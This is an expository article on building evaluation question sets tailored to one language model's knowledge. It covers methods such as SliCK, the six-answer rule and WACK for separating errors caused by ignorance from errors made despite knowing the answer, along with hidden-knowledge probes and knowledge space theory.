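# Test sets tailored to what one AI model knows

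## What a tailored test set is

A tailored test set is a set of questions that an evaluator chooses for one language model, using a rule based on the model's answers. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Evaluators normally give every model the same questions and compare the scores. With tailored sets, two models may get different questions. For example, each model might get only the questions it can answer, or only those it gets wrong.

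### Benchmarks, answers and prompts

The ordinary shared test is called a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a method of grading the answers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes benchmarks as a common measurement instrument, most useful when time, expertise or money is short. An item is a single question together with the answer that counts as correct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls one attempt at an item a trial.

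Much of the research on tailoring uses closed-book question answering, in which the model answers short factual questions without documents or web search. Its answers have to come from its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A typical question pool is SimpleQA, which has 4,326 factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on it.

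A model can answer the same question differently on different trials. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It can then take the most likely piece (greedy decoding) or pick one at random according to those probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature makes unlikely picks more or less common. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that some variation remains even at temperature zero, where chance should play no part, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

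Evaluators can use this variation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Any one of these answers could have looked like a simple mistake, but the three together suggest that the model didn't know the date.

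Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood a hallucination. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why models produce them. The first is that training on next-word prediction leaves a model prone to error on facts that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays, before any later training corrects it. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear often. The second reason is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

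The wording around a question can also affect the model's answer. A prompt is all the text a model receives, including instructions, worked examples and layout. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, for the national animal of Greenland. It answered "polar bear" when given a plain prompt and "Arctic fox" when the prompt told it to be factual and precise.

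Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of such flips, which they checked on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Inside the model a prompt becomes a long list of numbers, a vector *h*. For two prompts with the same meaning, the log-probability of the correct answer differs by at most roughly

‖∇ log *p*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

where the first factor is how steeply the log-probability changes as the vector moves, and the second is how far apart the two vectors lie. If the model drew prompts of like meaning together, the second factor would shrink and the answers would agree. In Llama-3.2-3B the opposite happened: the distance grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. A high ceiling on a difference does not prove that the difference is large, but Liu and Chu also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and the models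 became less sensitive to wording.

Changing the wording or format of a test can change which questions are hard for a model, even when its average score barely moves. This matters less to an evaluator who needs only the average than to one building a tailored set, which depends on results for individual questions. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports 15 models' answers to 2,365 school science questions in 32 versions, which differed in wording, order of options and number of worked examples. The accuracy of one very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, ranged over 26 points across the versions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B ranged over only 4 points, but a single version was still only a rough guide to which questions were hard for it, with a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect. No model's reliability exceeded 0.65.

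In a 2024 experiment reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues ran 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrases changed the models' rankings as well as their scores. The strongest recent models seem less sensitive to prompt changes. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models scored between 97% and 99% on the US law-school admission test whether they received no extra prompt, an expert persona or a strict answer format. But scores this high have little room to vary, and the test measures reasoning about a given text more than recall.

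A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains nothing or almost nothing, so without web search the model cannot recall later events. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. It can raise a score above what the model would get on unseen questions, and evaluators reduce the risk by keeping questions or answers private. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly, because they would need to know what was in the training data. The contest in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) required code that a model had certainly seen and code that it had certainly not seen, so the organisers first had to find models with a known training record.

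### Selecting, scoring and combining

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, break an evaluation into three steps. The evaluator selects items from a pool, scores the model's answer to each, and combines the scores into one result. With *m* for the model, *Q* for the pool and *q* for an item:

result(*m*) = AGGREGATE of SCORE(*m*, *q*), over all *q* in SELECT(*Q*)

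For ordinary accuracy, SELECT takes the whole pool of items, SCORE gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and AGGREGATE takes the mean. Only SCORE uses the model, so every model gets the same items.

Tailoring makes the first step, selection, depend on the model, so SELECT(*Q*) becomes SELECT(*Q*, *m*). Scoring can stay the same, but the way scores are combined sometimes has to change, because a mean over easy items isn't comparable to a mean over hard ones. Hofmann and colleagues therefore replace the mean with an estimate of ability that accounts for item difficulty.

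### Three bases of selection

An evaluator can select items because the model knows them, because it gets them wrong, or because they help measure its ability. An invented example shows how different the resulting sets can be. The evaluator has ordered the ten items below from easiest to hardest, based on earlier models' answers. Models A and B answer each item several times, and for simplicity, each model always gets a given item right or always gets it wrong.

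| Item | Question (answer) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of France? (Paris) | right | right |
| 2 | Author of *Hamlet*? (Shakespeare) | right | right |
| 3 | Chemical symbol for gold? (Au) | right | right |
| 4 | Year the Berlin Wall fell? (1989) | wrong | right |
| 5 | River through Baghdad? (Tigris) | wrong | right |
| 6 | Capital of Bhutan? (Thimphu) | right | wrong |
| 7 | Composer of *Norma*? (Bellini) | wrong | right |
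| 8 | Year of the Treaty of Tordesillas? (1494) | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | Discoverer of rhodium? (Wollaston) | wrong | right |
| 10 | Discoverer of the moon Umbriel? (Lassell) | wrong | wrong |

On the whole pool A scores 40% and B 70%. The pattern of right and wrong behind each figure is the model's knowledge state.

*What the model knows.* A's set is items 1, 2, 3 and 6. B's is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. An evaluator who wants to see whether a model will contradict a fact under pressure can start from such a set, because a failure is then hard to attribute to the model not knowing the fact. Deciding what counts as known is difficult, and researchers have several methods for it. An evaluator can build the opposite set without questioning the model first by using events after its training cutoff, which the model presumably does not know about.

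A tailored set can consist of *what the model gets wrong*, which is questions 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 for A, and 6, 8 and 10 for B. This suits someone looking for weaknesses. With real models, some wrong answers will come from missing knowledge, and others will be slips on questions that the model answers correctly under a different prompt.

A test set can be tailored to a model by choosing the items that are most informative about its level. An item that the model is almost sure to get right or wrong adds little to an estimate of how good it is. In the statistical model that Hofmann and colleagues use, an item is most informative when its difficulty matches the model's ability, which makes the chance of a right answer one half. Going by the number of right answers, A's level lies between items 4 and 5 and B's between 7 and 8. If the evaluator takes the four nearest items, A gets 3 to 6 and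 B gets 6 to 9. Each model answers two of its four correctly, so both score 50%, although B did much better on the whole pool. Adaptive testing selects items on this basis, using the answers so far to choose the next one.

Real models also differ in what they know, though by less than in the example. Simhi and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and counted a question as known only if the model got it right in all six of its answers, one greedy and five sampled. For each pair of models, they then divided the number of questions both knew by the number at least one knew. The result was about 0.8 on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and about 0.6 on Natural Questions, a collection of queries people typed into Google.

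### The same rule or the same set

An evaluator can apply a selection rule separately to each model, so that each gets its own test set, as Simhi and colleagues do. Or the evaluator can apply the rule once and give every model the resulting set. Hard benchmarks contain many questions chosen based on models' errors, and a fixed set of such questions is easy to mistake for a tailored one.

Humanity's Last Exam is a frozen set. Its makers wanted a harder test because models already scored above 90% on popular benchmarks, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The University of Sydney (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and that the organisers tried every question on leading models and removed those that a model could answer. All models were then given the same 2,500 remaining questions. The exam is therefore a shared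 set, but its contents depend on its selecting models, the ones whose answers decided which questions stayed.

In the invented example, the ranking depends on which model's errors make up the test set. If the evaluator builds a fixed set from A's errors and gives it to both models, A scores 0 out of 6 and B scores 4. If the set comes from B's errors, B scores 0 out of 3 and A scores 1, so the weaker model ranks higher. Building a separate set from each model's own errors removes this bias, but both models then score zero. Those scores are worthless, though the two sets may be just what the models' developers need as lists of errors.

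### Diagnosing one model and ranking several

Diagnosis means finding out what one model knows, where it fails and why, while ranking means putting several models in order. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to settle their purpose before choosing a benchmark, because the purpose determines how much must stay the same from model to model. It holds that graders and scoring criteria should always stay the same, but that prompts may differ if the aim is to see the best each model can do. Tailoring also allows the test items to differ.

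Testing models on different items does little harm when the goal is diagnosis, since one model's errors can be worth studying even if another model doesn't share them. To rank models, the evaluator has to show that results on different items still belong on the same scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, treats validity as a property of how people interpret scores, not of the test in isolation. On that view, the same tailored set can be good evidence of a model's weaknesses but poor evidence of its rank.

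Tailored test sets can still be used to rank models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, describes methods that give each model its own items to estimate its score on the full benchmark. One of them, TailoredBench, starts every model on the same small set of items and finds earlier models that gave similar answers. It then uses those models' records to choose further items and predict the new model's results on the rest.

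Whether an evaluator should tailor therefore depends on the purpose and on the evidence about four questions:

- What do shared sets miss? Two models with equal scores may know different things, and a wrong answer alone does not reveal whether the model lacked the fact.
- Can evaluators compare models that answered different items, and with what corrections?
- How does contamination bear on the choice? A model may appear to know an item only because the item was in its training data, and a rule that selects on knowledge will then keep it.
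- What does tailoring cost? Someone has to question the model before choosing its items. Ling and colleagues conclude that information specific to the model can improve the selection, but that it makes the sets harder to reuse and the tests harder to run in parallel.

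## How to tell what a model knows

To build a set of items that a model knows, an evaluator has to decide whether the model knows each item in the pool. Researchers can't simply read facts off a model's parameters, so they usually ask the model each question several times and count the right answers. Their methods differ in how many times they ask, how much they vary the prompt, and what they do with items that the model gets right only some of the time.

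### SliCK

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) suspected that fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it hallucinate more. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. To test their suspicion, they had to know which facts were new to the model, so they introduced SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which sorts questions into four categories for a given model.

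Their questions came from EntityQuestions, which turns entries in the Wikidata database into short factual questions. For each question they estimated a quantity called P_Correct, the probability that the model gives the correct answer:

1. They put four worked examples of the same kind in front of the question. A question about one person's occupation, for instance, followed four questions and answers about other people's occupations.
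2. From this prompt they generated one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5.
3. They did this with ten random choices of worked examples, which gave 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers.
4. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly. The share of right answers among the greedy ones estimates P_Correct at temperature zero, and the share among the sampled ones estimates it at higher temperatures.

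The two shares determine the category. The last column gives the results for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model.

| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all right | any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some right | any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
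| WeaklyKnown | none right | at least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | none right | none right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The shares varied a lot with the type of question. About 56% of the questions asking which country a place is in were HighlyKnown, but only 3% of those asking for a musician's record label.

Such a classification is hard to check because there is no independent record of what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues checked theirs by fine-tuning the model on facts that did not overlap with the test questions, so that it could not learn the test answers in the process, and then measuring its accuracy in each category. After fine-tuning on a natural mix of questions, the model answered 98% of HighlyKnown questions correctly, 68% of MaybeKnown, 14% of WeaklyKnown and 2% of Unknown. Accuracy on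 Unknown questions did not exceed 3.2% in any of the fine-tuned versions they tried.

"Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?" also compares SliCK with P(True), the probability that a model assigns to "true" when shown a question with a proposed answer. The fine-tuned model got many more questions right in the set that low P(True) scores marked as unknown than in an equally large set that SliCK marked as unknown. SliCK's Unknown category was also less reliable with fewer than ten prompts.

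These checks support the order of the four categories. They are weaker evidence that the model lacks the answers to Unknown questions, because both the categories and the checks depend on the model producing the answer when asked. If a model held a fact that neither prompting nor this kind of fine-tuning brought out, SliCK would label the question Unknown and the checks would not reveal the error.

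The original study applied SliCK to only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) later applied it to models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, keeping only the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions. As the models learned Unknown facts, their accuracy on HighlyKnown facts left out of the training fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. It stayed stable when the models were trained on HighlyKnown facts alone. So the two outer categories predict how training will affect these models too, but the study didn't test the middle ones.

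Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a looser rule in *Inside-Out*. To train a classifier, they needed questions whose answers a model probably knew, and they accepted any question for which the model's single greedy answer was correct. This takes much less compute than generating 170 answers per question, and a few mislabelled examples do less harm in a classifier's training data than in a test set.

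### The six-answer rule

Simhi and colleagues use a six-answer rule based on SliCK to separate errors caused by ignorance from errors made despite knowledge. After giving the model three worked examples, they generate one greedy answer and sample five more at a temperature of 0.5. They count the item as known if all six contain the correct answer and as unknown if none does. They discard all other items.

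This rule classified 15,829 questions in the TriviaQA sample as known to Llama-3.1-8B and 7,356 as unknown. For Natural Questions, it classified 7,038 as known and 14,739 as unknown.

How often does the rule mislabel an item? Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

P(known) = *p*⁶ and P(unknown) = (1 − *p*)⁶

and the rule discards the item in all other cases.

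| Chance that one answer is right | Known | Unknown | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | about 0% | 6% |
| 90% | 53% | about 0% | 47% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 97% |
| 10% | about 0% | 53% | 47% |
| 1% | about 0% | 94% | 6% |

An item enters the known set only if the model answers it correctly six times in a row, so an item that the model answers correctly 90% of the time has only about a 53% chance of entering. This wastes items, but it keeps out most of those the model is unsure of, because an item at 50% gets in only once in 64 tries. The unknown set, which requires six wrong answers in a row, is more of a problem. An item that the model answers correctly 10% of the time enters it more often than not, although the model evidently knows something about the answer. Even an item at 39% would enter about one time in twenty.

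SliCK's 170 answers make this much less likely. If the answers are again independent, an item the model gets right 10% of the time would almost never end up in SliCK's Unknown category, and an item it gets right 1% of the time would end up there in about 18% of cases.

Real answers are not independent, however. The greedy answer involves no chance, and for an item the model gets right in 90% of samples, it will nearly always be right. This raises the probability of a "known" label from 0.9⁶ to about 0.9⁵, or 59%. The shared prompt matters more. If the model always gets an item right with one set of worked examples and always gets it wrong with another, six answers to a single prompt will all be right or all be wrong. The rule will then never discard the item, and its label will depend on which examples the evaluator used. SliCK uses ten prompts, so it would detect the inconsistency and classify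 the item as MaybeKnown.

The difference in prompts may help explain why the two studies found such different shares of questions in the middle of the range. SliCK's two middle categories held 40% of the questions, while Simhi and colleagues found only about 5% in between when they tested their method on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The models and questions also differed, so the prompts are probably not the only reason.

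Simhi and colleagues tested how much their settings mattered by labelling those 1,000 questions under eight configurations, changing the worked examples, the temperature, the number of answers or their length. On average, two configurations agreed on 92% to 94% of the labels, depending on the model. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when one of the prompts had no worked examples. The labels are therefore fairly stable, though this doesn't show that they are correct.

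The all-or-nothing rule suits an evaluator who needs a clean set of known items and has plenty of questions to spare. Six answers are too few for building a set of unknown items.

### Lucky guesses

A model can give the right answer without knowing it, for example by guessing on a multiple-choice test. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Six independent guesses are all right only once in 4,096 tries, so repeating the question helps rule out luck, but the evaluator has to shuffle the options each time. Otherwise, a model that doesn't know the answer may favour one position, such as option B, and be right every time if the correct answer stays there.

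*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the options of each multiple-choice question so that each letter is correct in exactly two of eight attempts. A model that always picks the same letter then scores 25%. Shuffling doesn't help with a model that can rule out two options and guesses between the other two. That model would pass a test requiring six correct answers out of six once in 64 tries, on average. More fundamentally, a multiple-choice question tests whether the model recognises an answer, which is easier than producing it.

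Open questions can also reward guessing if there are few plausible answers. SliCK counts a question as WeaklyKnown if even one of 160 sampled answers is right. In the example about Scott McGrew, the model's other answers included film director, actor and musician. A model that guesses common occupations will eventually say "journalist", even if it knows nothing about him. The low accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions after fine-tuning is consistent with guessing, but also with weak knowledge. An evaluator building a set of known items should leave this category out. *Inside-Out* reduces the problem by asking only about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, where a blind guess is rarely right.

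### Right answers in other words

Exact matching rejects "New York City" if the reference answer is "NYC". Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that SliCK had marked wrong. Ninety were wrong, six were correct answers in different words, and four were more or less specific than the reference answer. If a model always words a correct answer differently from the reference, the item will go into the unknown set however often the evaluator asks the question.

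Most of the newer studies use another language model as the judge. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, with people on 200 answers. The two agreed on 92%, and the judge never accepted an answer that the people had rejected. Calderon and colleagues let their judge mark answers as partially correct or impossible to grade, and excluded these answers, which made up less than 5% of the total. In their comparison, judges based on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 agreed 98.2% of the time.

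A model that knows a fact should also be able to answer more than one question about it. Calderon and colleagues asked four questions about each fact, two in each direction. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Rephrasing a question had no significant effect on overall results in any of 104 statistical tests, though results on individual items may still have changed. Reversing the direction made questions harder for GPT-5, which could answer 83% of the direct questions about facts it had stored, by their definition, but only 74% of the reverse ones. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for most models, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but could not always recall it when asked in reverse.

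### Answers found by reasoning or search

An answer the model finds by web search doesn't count as known, so closed-book tests turn search off. Answers reached by reasoning are harder to classify, because many current models write a long chain of intermediate text before answering, and all of that text comes from the model itself.

Reasoning may help with an arithmetic problem because the model works out an answer that it never stored. Why it should help with a question like "Who is the author of this book?" is less obvious, since there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning on and off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They generated up to 100 answers to each question, and most of the questions were simple factual ones. With reasoning on, the models found correct answers to more questions, in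 some cases nearly twice as many. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

In experiments, reasoning made Gemini-2.5-Flash more accurate on simple factual questions for two reasons. Some of the gain came from extra computation alone. With the reasoning replaced by the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The rest came largely from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning. Showing the model these facts with reasoning off, after removing any that gave away the answer, recovered most of the benefit. So for simple factual questions, reasoning seems mainly to help the model retrieve what it has already stored.

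A small change to the prompt can slightly improve a model's recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, also from 2026, reports that telling the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions.

An item can therefore be known with reasoning on and unknown with it off, and both labels are correct. The evaluator should measure knowledge in the same mode the model will use for the test. Otherwise, a set of "unknown" items selected with reasoning off may contain many that the model answers correctly with reasoning on.

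### Hidden knowledge

A model may also contain information about the right answer that never shows up in what it writes. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge in a way that makes this measurable. The evaluator collects many candidate answers to a question, has each one scored by some method that uses the model, and checks how often the correct answers score higher than the wrong ones:

K = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all correct–wrong pairs)

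The scoring method can be external, using only the probabilities the model assigns to text, or internal, using the intermediate numbers the model computes to reach an answer. For their internal method, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from these numbers whether an answer is correct. If the probe ranks answers better than every external method, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

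In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the candidates by the model's probability of generating them put only three of the eight pairs in the right order, with "BMW" first at 76%, "Volvo" second at about 1%, and "Volvo Buses" last. P(True) got five pairs right, and the probe got all eight, although the model had not written "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

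The same test covered about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the model never generated the reference answer in 1,000 tries, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which included the model giving the answer a probability below 1%.

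Some of these cases could be luck, especially where there were few wrong candidates. A probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong, so its results may also reflect what it learned in training rather than what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training data, so it can't have learned the answers there, but it could have learned something general about what correct answers look like. The advantage still appeared for every model and every type of question they tried.

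Later work has looked for the same thing without examining the model's internals. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for right answers, and kept the tested facts out of the training. Before training, they generated 128 answers to each test question. Among the questions the model first got wrong, training corrected the answers to about 52% of those with 9 to 16 right answers out of 128, and to 6% to 13% of those with none. A few of these may be luckier guesses, but the result makes it hard to assume that a model lacks a fact because it never produced it. Yang and colleagues call their count a practical stand-in for how easily the model produces a fact, not proof that the fact is stored or absent.

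Calderon and colleagues separate storage from recall by changing the context. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted a fact as encoded if the model supplied it in more than half of eight attempts, either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. They counted a fact as known only if the model passed the same threshold on all four of the direct and reverse questions, without the surrounding text.

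Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. The gap between encoding and recall was largest for obscure subjects. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% from the most-read, but it could recall only 63% of the encoded facts from the least-read pages, compared with 85% from the most-read. In the models built for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and at most a fifth of those that were not encoded.

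Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but the model may sometimes have guessed the answer from the surrounding text, which would make their estimate of the encoded share too high. Their results also suggest a less mysterious explanation for hidden knowledge, which is that the model could give the answer if the prompt were closer to the text it learned from.

An evaluator need not add hidden facts to a set of known items. A test of whether a model will abandon a correct answer under pressure, for example, works only if the model first gives that answer. Hidden knowledge matters more for sets of unknown items, because the model may be able to answer some of them after a different prompt or further training. None of these methods screens out items that the model knows only from a leaked test.

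### Knowledge space theory

The term "knowledge state" comes from research on teaching. Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne founded knowledge space theory in 1985 because they thought test scores threw away too much information. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015), a later introduction, points out that the SAT, a US college admission test, sorts students into a few dozen ordered categories. Doignon and Falmagne wanted an assessment to find the exact set of problem types a student has mastered, which they call the student's knowledge state.

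Only some sets of problem types are possible states, because some types are prerequisites of others. A student who can solve quadratic equations, for example, can normally solve linear ones too. If problem type *p* is a prerequisite of *q*, any state that contains *q* must also contain *p*. Ten problem types can form 1,024 sets, but in Doignon and Falmagne's example from beginning algebra, only 34 of them are possible states. Ruling out the other sets greatly reduces the testing needed. A full algebra course can have 650 problem types and many millions of states, yet ALEKS, a teaching system based on the theory, can find a student's state with 25 to 35 questions.

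Researchers have recently applied knowledge space theory to language models in two ways. In *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, Steiner and Hochweber (2026) told six models which mathematics tasks a learner had mastered and asked which tasks the learner was ready for next. The models listed exactly the right tasks 61% of the time from descriptions alone, and 96% when they also received the prerequisites. This measures how well models can reason about a learner's knowledge state, not what the models themselves know.

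Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) studied models' own knowledge states in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*. They gave eight models 4,118 mathematics questions and compared the results with the records of 18,066 students. For each correct answer, they checked whether the model or student had also answered all the prerequisite questions correctly. This was true of 73% of the students' correct answers and 48% of those from the best model, Qwen3-80B, even though the model's overall accuracy was higher (92.5% against 79.6%).

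The comparison has weaknesses. Another model labeled the concepts in each question, and it was right in only 79% of the 400 cases that Cui and colleagues checked by hand. But the gap between the students and the best model was about as large when they used only the questions with confirmed labels. They also judged what a model knows from one answer per question, so an occasional slip counts as missing knowledge. A question had 16 prerequisites on average, and a model that slips at random on 7.5% of questions would get all 16 right only about 29% of the time. Educational researchers have long included careless errors and lucky guesses in their statistical models for this reason. Asking each question several times, as SliCK does, would show how many of the apparent gaps are slips.

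If the finding holds, evaluators can't assume that a model that solves hard problems will also solve the easier problems that the hard ones depend on. Trivia questions hardly depend on each other at all, since nobody needs to know the capital of France before learning who composed *Norma*. A model could therefore know almost any combination of items, and evaluators can't use prerequisites to decide which ones to skip.

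## Ignorance and error: what a shared question set does not separate

Two models can get the same question wrong for different reasons. One may never have learned the answer, while the other would give it under a slightly different prompt. The main argument for tailored test sets starts from this difference:

1. A model can answer wrongly because it lacks the fact, or answer wrongly despite having it.
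2. These two kinds of error need different remedies.
3. Models differ in which questions lead to which kind of error.
4. So a test set whose labels record only which answers are true can't show which kind of error a given model makes.

Simhi and colleagues made this argument in the study that introduced the six-answer rule. They call an error from ignorance HK− and an error despite knowledge HK+.

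### How WACK sorts a model's errors

WACK, short for "Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge", is a procedure for building a labelled set of questions for one model. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, a paper on steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal numbers while it produces an answer. Steering adds no facts, so at best it can bring out an answer the model already has. They therefore argued that steering can be properly tested only on questions whose answers the model knows. For each of two models, Llama-2-7B and the fine-tuned Goat-7B, they sampled five answers to each question and kept the question if at least four were right.

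The second version of WACK, from the study that introduced the HK labels, covers Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. It has three steps:

1. Draw 30,000 questions with short answers from TriviaQA and another 30,000 from Natural Questions.
2. Ask the model each question with a neutral prompt and apply the six-answer rule. Label the unknown questions HK−, keep the known ones for the next step and discard the rest.
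3. Ask each known question again with a changed prompt and take the greedy answer. If it contains the correct answer, label the question "factually correct", and otherwise HK+.

Simhi and colleagues tested three models with four kinds of changed prompt. The last two columns show how many known questions the models then got wrong, from the lowest model to the highest.

| Setting | What the prompt adds | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
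|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | An instruction to be accurate, such as "Deliver answers that are both truthful and exact" | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| Persona | A request for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| Alice-Bob | A story, with typos, about two students who only need to pass a hard test, in which the weaker one answers | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Snowballing | Three other questions with wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France | 11–18% | 16–24% |

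The Snowballing figures show that wrong examples in the prompt can mislead a model about things it knows. The Truthful figures are harder to interpret because Simhi and colleagues did not try a second neutral prompt. Any change of wording might have produced about as many errors as the instruction to be accurate did. That would still support the first premise, since the model gave the right answer six times under one prompt and a wrong one under another.

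Some of these errors may be correct answers worded differently, because WACK looks for an exact match. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked forty errors by hand in *HACK*, a follow-up with the same three models, and found only one such case. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) had more trouble in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, especially with instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Their filters for synonyms, near matches and missing answers removed between 10% and 45% of the errors. They made the filters deliberately strict, so the true share of mislabelled errors is probably lower.

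Most of these small models' errors still came from ignorance. On TriviaQA, errors made despite knowing the answer (HK+) were about 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's labelled errors in the Truthful setting (842 errors) and about 19% in the Snowballing setting (1,675 errors).

WACK starts from the same pool of questions for every model, and only the labels differ. The argument's conclusion is likewise about shared labels rather than shared questions. An evaluator could give every model the same questions, then sort each model's errors by asking the questions again. This would produce a tailored set for each model without anyone having to write new questions.

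### Different remedies

A model that lacks a fact needs an outside source, or it should decline to answer. If it has the fact but still answers wrongly, a better prompt might be enough. Simhi and colleagues tested such a prompt on 500 errors where the model had the fact (HK+) and 500 where it lacked it (HK−). They added an instruction to answer factually and precisely despite any errors in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the HK+ errors, depending on the model, dataset and setting, but only about 1% to 3% of the HK− errors. They attribute the few HK− corrections to questions that the rule had mislabelled.

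A second wording of the instruction corrected 8% to 26% of the HK+ errors and, as before, about 1% to 3% of the HK− errors. The largest change was for Mistral in the Snowballing setting, where the corrected share fell from about half to less than a fifth. HK+ errors were still corrected more often than HK− errors, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the instruction's wording. Under either wording, most HK+ errors remained in most settings.

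The way the questions were labeled makes some difference between HK+ and HK− results likely. The model has already answered every HK+ question correctly under one prompt, so almost any new prompt might produce the right answer again, while it has failed every HK− question six times. Without a control prompt that changes the wording but gives no advice, the experiment can't show that the advice itself helped.

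*HACK* tests a steering vector, which leaves the prompt unchanged. The vector is the difference between the model's average internal state when it answers correctly and when it answers wrongly. On TriviaQA, adding it corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. The gap is narrower than with the corrective prompt. Steering also corrected a larger share of HK− errors than the prompt did, which suggests that the model was not simply ignorant of the answers to some of those questions. This fits the six-answer rule, which lets many such questions into the unknown set.

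In a broader study, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted errors in a similar way. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When an answer was wrong, they asked again with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. They use "semantic illusion" for an error that at least one of these changes corrects, and "confabulation" for a confident error that none of them corrects. They then tested 14 published methods from other researchers for detecting or correcting hallucinations, none of which had access to the paraphrases or the labels.

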